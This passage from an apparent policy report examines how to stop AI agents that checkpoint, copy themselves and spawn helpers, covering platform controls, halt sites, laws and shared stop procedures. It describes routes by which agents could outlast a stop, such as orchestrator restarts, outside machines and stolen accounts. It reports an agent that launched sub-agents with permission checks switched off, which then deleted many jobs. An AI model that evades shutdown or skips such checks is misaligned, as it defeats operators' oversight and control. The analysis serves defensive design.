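A stronger measure is to cut the connection. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* shows how hard this is for a company that has to keep working. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity. These lacked matching physical security, but the company planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. In November it delayed its next model by six weeks to work on security, and CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address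 security* (2026) reports that it may extend the delay in January.

### Limits on helpers and rented machines

An agent can also leave its state with the helpers it starts. Limiting how many helpers each agent may start still lets the total grow quickly. If every agent may start ten, one agent can have 1,110 descendants after three generations. A limit on an agent and all its descendants, say twenty in total, holds no matter which of them starts the others. The platform has to count them, because an agent with a command line can start another harness without reporting it.

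Sub-agents' permissions need a limit too. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster, and outdated instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off. Neither the agent nor its sub-agents were monitored automatically, and staff discovered them only after one had deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes it meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agent from skipping the checks.

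A copy that runs on its own weights needs a suitable processor. The April report observes that these processors are so valuable that many employees might notice unauthorised use, while fewer would notice a copy that only sent extra requests to the company's models. It rates this kind of monitoring as weak protection. Fixed quotas are firmer because they do not depend on anyone noticing. A spending limit on a shared account, like a budget in the population ledger, covers all the copies together. To rent a machine outside the operator's systems, an agent needs money and usually an account, so the operator can withhold payment details from any agent that doesn't need to buy computing power. The agent could still use stolen accounts or machines it has broken into. These limits will also slow down legitimate work that needs hundreds of helpers, unless the operator makes an exception.

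### Software designed to keep agents running

The need for reliability is the strongest pressure against all these limits. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of companies in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action and 42% had lost revenue through agent failures. AWS rates the lack of checkpoints as a high risk.

Some engineers consider checkpoints too weak. *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency* (van Dongen, 2026) argues for *durable execution*, in which a separate program called an orchestrator records every step and continues an interrupted task from the exact point of failure. This avoids the repeated steps that ordinary checkpoints allow. Van Dongen's company, Restate, makes such an orchestrator.

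Several features that she recommends would also help an agent to survive a stop:

- The orchestrator detects a dead process and restarts its work within milliseconds. Killing A at 12:07 would hardly interrupt it.
- Timers and requests for approval survive restarts. An approval can wait six weeks at no cost, and a click at the end of that time wakes the agent.
- Copies of the record in several regions protect the work if one region fails.
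- Each run resumes on the version of the code it started with. If the operator adds a check for stop orders to the code on Monday, an agent that has been waiting since Friday resumes without it.

But the orchestrator also has most of the features needed to stop an agent. It lets only one process at a time continue a task and fences out any that it has replaced. If it also treated a stop order as final, it could refuse to restart A and reject anything A tried to add to the record. Van Dongen aims for code that "runs to completion no matter what". An operator needs an exception for stop orders, enforced by the orchestrator rather than by the agent's own code.

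### What fewer checkpoints would cost

An operator could also save less often. In the running example, each agent had worked for ten hours by 02:00. Suppose crashes occur at random, once every 20 hours on average for each agent, and ignore the time needed to save and restart. If a job needs W hours of work, saves every τ hours and crashes at a rate of r per hour, its expected duration is

(W/τ) × (e^(rτ) − 1)/r.

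For a job with no checkpoints, τ equals W.

| Checkpoints | Average loss in a crash near the tenth hour | Expected extra time for a ten-hour job | Copies at 02:00, if the platform keeps all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 480 |
| Every hour | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 80 |
| Never | 10 hours | 3 hours | 0 |

Three extra hours might be acceptable for some ten-hour jobs. But a 100-hour job without checkpoints would take about 123 days on average, because it would have to run for 100 hours straight without a crash. If it saved every ten minutes, it would take on average only 25 minutes longer than the 100 hours.

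Saving every hour instead of every ten minutes does little to make a shutdown more reliable, since anyone who wants to restart an agent needs only one checkpoint. It is better to save often and keep few checkpoints. If the platform kept only the latest checkpoint of each agent in two regions, there would be eight copies at 02:00, and recovery from a crash would be as fast as with 480 copies. Keeping two or three checkpoints for each agent would allow recovery even if one file were damaged.

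### Ratings for three kinds of agent

How well each control works depends on who runs the model and who owns the machine. In the table, *strong* means the control covers nearly everything it is meant to cover, *partial* means an ordinary agent could find a way around it, and *none* means the operator cannot apply it. The first two columns assume the agent has no administrator rights over the control.

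| Control | Hosted closed model | Open-weight model on the operator's machines | Copy on a machine outside the operator's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform writes the checkpoints | Partial: the agent can write a summary | Partial: the same gap | None |
| Stored state expires | Partial: the provider or customer may keep logs for longer | Strong for the operator's own storage | None |
| Key released only after a check for a stop order | Strong for encrypted checkpoints | Strong for encrypted checkpoints | Strong for a stolen encrypted checkpoint, none for a running copy |
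| Attestation and counters | Strong against stale restores, where the hardware supports them | Strong against stale restores, where the hardware supports them | Strong for a stolen sealed checkpoint, none for other state |
| Short-lived machines without writable storage | Partial: shared services can hold notes | Partial: the same gap | None |
| Bandwidth caps | Strong for the provider's private weights if detection is fast enough, close to none for agent state | Close to none, because the weights are public and the state is small | None |
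| Limits on helpers | Strong for helpers started through the platform, partial for others | Strong for helpers started through the platform, partial for others | None |
| Limits on computing power | Strong for calls through the operator's account | Strong for the operator's own processors | Partial: depends on cloud and payment companies |

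## Stopping an agent that spans several operators

In the running example, the operator controls only A's machine, and other companies control the rest. To stop everything, the operator has to ask these companies for help, and they may not be able to tell which of their customers' activities are involved.

Suppose A, B and D use a hosted model from one company, while C uses an open-weight model on the customer's own server. C can therefore keep reasoning during the partition.

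### Six places to apply a halt

Perez lists six sites at which someone can halt a running agent, and different parties usually control them.

| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt there stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The model's provider | New steps by A, B and D | C, and actions already requested |
| Connections to tools and services | The company that deploys the agent | New actions through those connections | The agents, which may retry or find another route |
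| The server running the agent's program | The deployer or its cloud provider | A, B and D, or C, depending on who acts | The 03:00 job, and any copy restored elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | The model's provider | Reasoning by A, B and D, and by everyone else who relies on those servers | The agents' programs, and C |
| The processors | A chip maker or regulator | Any model on the affected chips | Programs on other processors |
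| The power supply | A utility or data centre | Everything on the machines that lose power | Everything elsewhere, including stored checkpoints |

For C, the customer controls both the program and the model, so shutting down one server stops both. Even stopping the agent at all six sites would not cancel the queued payment.

Halting an agent at the processors is mostly a proposal. Export controls govern who may buy advanced chips, but they do not switch off chips already in use. Perez cites designs in which a chip works only while its manufacturer or a regulator keeps renewing a licence. Such a lease on computing power could halt C despite the partition. With a 24-hour licence, C's model would stop within a day of the last renewal, but so would every other program that needed the same chip.

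The channel through which agents communicate, such as the OpenAI agents' message board, may be a seventh site. Closing such a channel would stop agents from sharing work there, though each could continue alone.

The order of the halts also matters, because cutting A's power first could corrupt the logs that show which agents and jobs A started. In the example, the operator should probably contact the payment service and the scheduler first, since their pending work can go ahead without an agent. The model's provider comes next, because one request there can cut off three agents' access to the model. The companies that run the machines can then save the logs and end the processes. Perez found no law that sets such an order.

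### Hosted models and open weights

The provider of a hosted model can cut off all its users at once, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, went only to selected organisations. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to an Axios report that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

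The government's stated reason was a demonstrated way to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block that method. Access returned in stages, and Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal.

A similar withdrawal would stop A, B and D from reasoning within minutes of the company's decision, but it would also cut off every other customer. The agents' programs would keep running, and any that could switch to another company's model might continue. Anthropic argued that other public models had comparable abilities.

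No company has this power over an open-weight model such as C's, because nobody can recall the weights. A cloud provider can stop only the copies on its own machines, and none of the laws in Perez's survey is directed at the sites that distribute weights.

C is easier to stop than its model, because the customer can switch off the server. The partition blocks the operator's commands, but the operator may still be able to telephone the customer. C could then stop at 02:10 rather than 04:00 if the customer has somebody on duty at night who knows what to do.

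### What the law requires

The seven binding laws in Perez's survey come from the EU, China, South Korea, Vietnam and California. Only three provide a way to stop an AI system in operation. Most of the others provide for suspending a service. California's law requires a provider to revoke the licence of a customer who has modified a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated.

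The stop-button rule in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that a human overseer can halt a high-risk system "in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state, and no public authority may press the stop button. If a company using the system has reason to think it presents a risk, the company must suspend its use and notify the provider or distributor and the authorities, but nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running.

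Two Asian laws give public bodies more direct powers. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. In Vietnam, the authorities may order a temporary suspension after a serious incident.

The United States has no federal law of this kind. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July, would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do any of these. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users where practical, and confirm that it had carried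 out the order. The department would then check, for example by inspecting the site. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

The bill covers only systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and only companies that offer such systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It might apply to the company that provides the model that A, B and D use, but probably not to the second provider, the customer or the payment service. The emergency power also applies only after an incident, such as sabotage of a shutdown instruction or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people.

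The kill switch bill excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the July break-in at Hugging Face, disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not have covered it.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Ted Lieu, one of its two sponsors, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. In September the Senate blocked a unanimous-consent request to advance a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

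California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The definition covered the training of a model, the model itself and all derivatives under the developer's control. The bill would also have required operators of computing clusters to have a shutdown capability in some circumstances.

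None of these texts deals fully with an agent that can save and copy its state.

| Law or bill | Copies elsewhere | Saved agent state | Resumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No specific rule, though a recall can disable systems already supplied to other companies | No rule | No rule on who may approve it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | No rule | Weights and operating data must be kept; no rule on checkpoints | No conditions |
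| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Only model derivatives under the developer's control | Not in the definition of a full shutdown | Not in the definition |

A company could fully obey an order under the AI Kill Switch Act and still leave all 480 checkpoints in the running example ready to load. If somebody then loaded one with a different model, the company's shutdown would have no effect on the restored agent.

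### A stop procedure that companies could share

Voluntary cooperation can work, but it gives no participant the power to compel the others. After the Conficker worm began to spread in November 2008, antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage domain names worked together to contain it. Perez quotes a participant as saying that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", because members would have left.

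Companies can agree on more before they connect their agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents under one organisation, agents from several organisations under shared rules, and agents on the open internet with no central authority. A common stop procedure is most realistic under shared rules, and that arrangement would suit the operator, the second provider, the customer and the payment service. Perez proposes that a plan made before deployment should bind every party whose help is needed for a stop. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on technical access and assistance, but only for complying with the Act, so the agreement need not cover what they owe each other during a stop.

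Such a plan would need *shared identifiers*. At 02:00 the second provider may know B only as a customer's account, while the model's provider knows it as an access key, so neither can see that B descends from A. If every request carried an identifier linked to the original grant of authority, each company could find and stop the right activity without interrupting its other customers. Anthropic had a similar problem in June.

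An agent's identifier also has to lead to whoever is responsible for the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and has permission to connect, but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper proposes an independent registry that ties each agent to at least one identified person or company. In the example, the second provider could use the registry to find out who may give orders about B. A registry would help less with an agent that copied itself onto a stolen server, since nobody would have registered the copy.

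The companies would also need a *common format* for stop orders, so that staff or software could act on one immediately. The order at 02:00 might contain:

- a unique number and the time of the decision
- the earliest agent covered, with all its descendants, including any that start later
- the actions required, such as refusing new requests, ending processes, cancelling pending jobs and sealing checkpoints
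- the logs to preserve before anyone shuts down a machine
- deadlines for an acknowledgement and a full report
- the name of whoever may approve a resumption
- a digital signature

The receiving company must authenticate the order and check that the sender is allowed to stop this particular agent. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had merely changed a display name to match the owner's. The check should therefore run in a system that the agent cannot influence or override.

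A *duty to answer* keeps an order from going unread. The contract could require an acknowledgement within five minutes and, within four hours, a full report that uses the quiescence protocol's three answers. It should also require a telephone contact for network failures. The customer would still owe the operator the full report if it switched off C's server after a call at 02:05.

*Rules for resuming* have to bind every company, or one of them may restart its part while the others are still investigating. Each agent should need a fresh grant of authority, and access could return in stages, as it did for Fable. Perez recommends that a public authority's emergency order lapse after a short period unless the authority shows that the order is still necessary. If the lapse only removes the authority's objection to a restart, this is compatible with the rule that a stop order should never expire,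 because the agents stay stopped until somebody entitled to restart them decides to do so.

### Harm from mistaken or malicious stops

A shared procedure lets more people interrupt an agent, which creates more opportunities for error and sabotage. Suppose twenty organisations can each stop the same agents, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of sending a wrongful order. The chance of at least one wrongful stop in a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Limiting each organisation's orders to its own part of the system reduces the damage from a wrongful order, but a justified order then leaves the rest of the system running.

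Some work is dangerous to interrupt. Operators of a chemical plant have to shut it down in a fixed sequence, because a sudden halt can cause an explosion or a toxic release. An agent that controls such equipment needs a planned handover to people or simpler software. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government would consider requiring companies to be able to move work that depends on an AI system to a backup system or an earlier version. The government would also weigh the risk to critical infrastructure. Perez goes further and proposes a duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service without AI.

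Hiding the stop button is also risky. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalators' stop buttons for fear of pranksters, and put up prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider. Perez also analysed 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI and found that in about 80% nothing stopped the system. That percentage is approximate, because two language models classified the incidents. When Perez checked 24 cases on which the models agreed, he overruled them in five. The incidents come from a database of harm done by AI, so they cannot show how often a wrongful stop causes harm, but they suggest that too few stops are a real problem at present.

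*Concentration of power* is harder to fix with better engineering. Anyone who can stop every agent in an economy can also use that power to silence a critic or ruin a competitor. In June the US government disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. The managers of a central agent registry or a chip-licensing system would have similar power, and Blycha and colleagues list how to govern their registry as an open question.

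Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the department would have to report each order to Congress, and the company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and then go to court. The request would not suspend the order, and it would count as refused if the department did not reply within five days. This is reasonable when delay could be deadly, but five days without its main product could badly damage a company that had done nothing wrong. Perez proposes that each emergency order state its reasons, target a specified activity and expire, which would limit that damage.

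Delaying irreversible actions can also reduce the pressure for hasty stops. If the payment service held large transfers for an hour, the operator could check a doubtful alarm before deciding whether to stop the agents. But the delay would inconvenience every honest customer, so Perez would limit it to actions whose potential harm justifies it.

### Measures that affect a whole network

Every method described so far requires someone who can identify the agent and control a machine or service it depends on. If copies that held their own weights spread across many countries and resisted removal, governments might consider acting on whole networks instead.

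In a 2025 study for the research organisation RAND, Michael Vermeer examined three such options: disabling electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions high above the Earth, shutting down the global internet, and using specialised AI programs against the rogue AI. He did not find a dependable solution among them.

An internet shutdown would be a deliberate partition. In the running example, A, B and D would lose their hosted model, and agents with enforced leases would halt when those leases expired. C would keep reasoning on the customer's server, just as it does from 02:00 to 04:00. The shutdown would stop copies from spreading over the internet, but it would also prevent operators from using it to send stop orders, raise minimum tokens or collect reports. It would cut off hospitals, banks and much of the effort to find the copies. When the connection returned, any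 surviving copy could start spreading again.

An electromagnetic pulse could destroy machines that a shutdown would leave running, but it would also destroy other people's equipment, and a checkpoint on a backup tape might survive. Specialised AI programs would do less damage if they worked as intended. But to reach copies on machines whose owners did not cooperate, they would have to break in and spread much as the rogue agent had, and someone would need a reliable way to stop them too.
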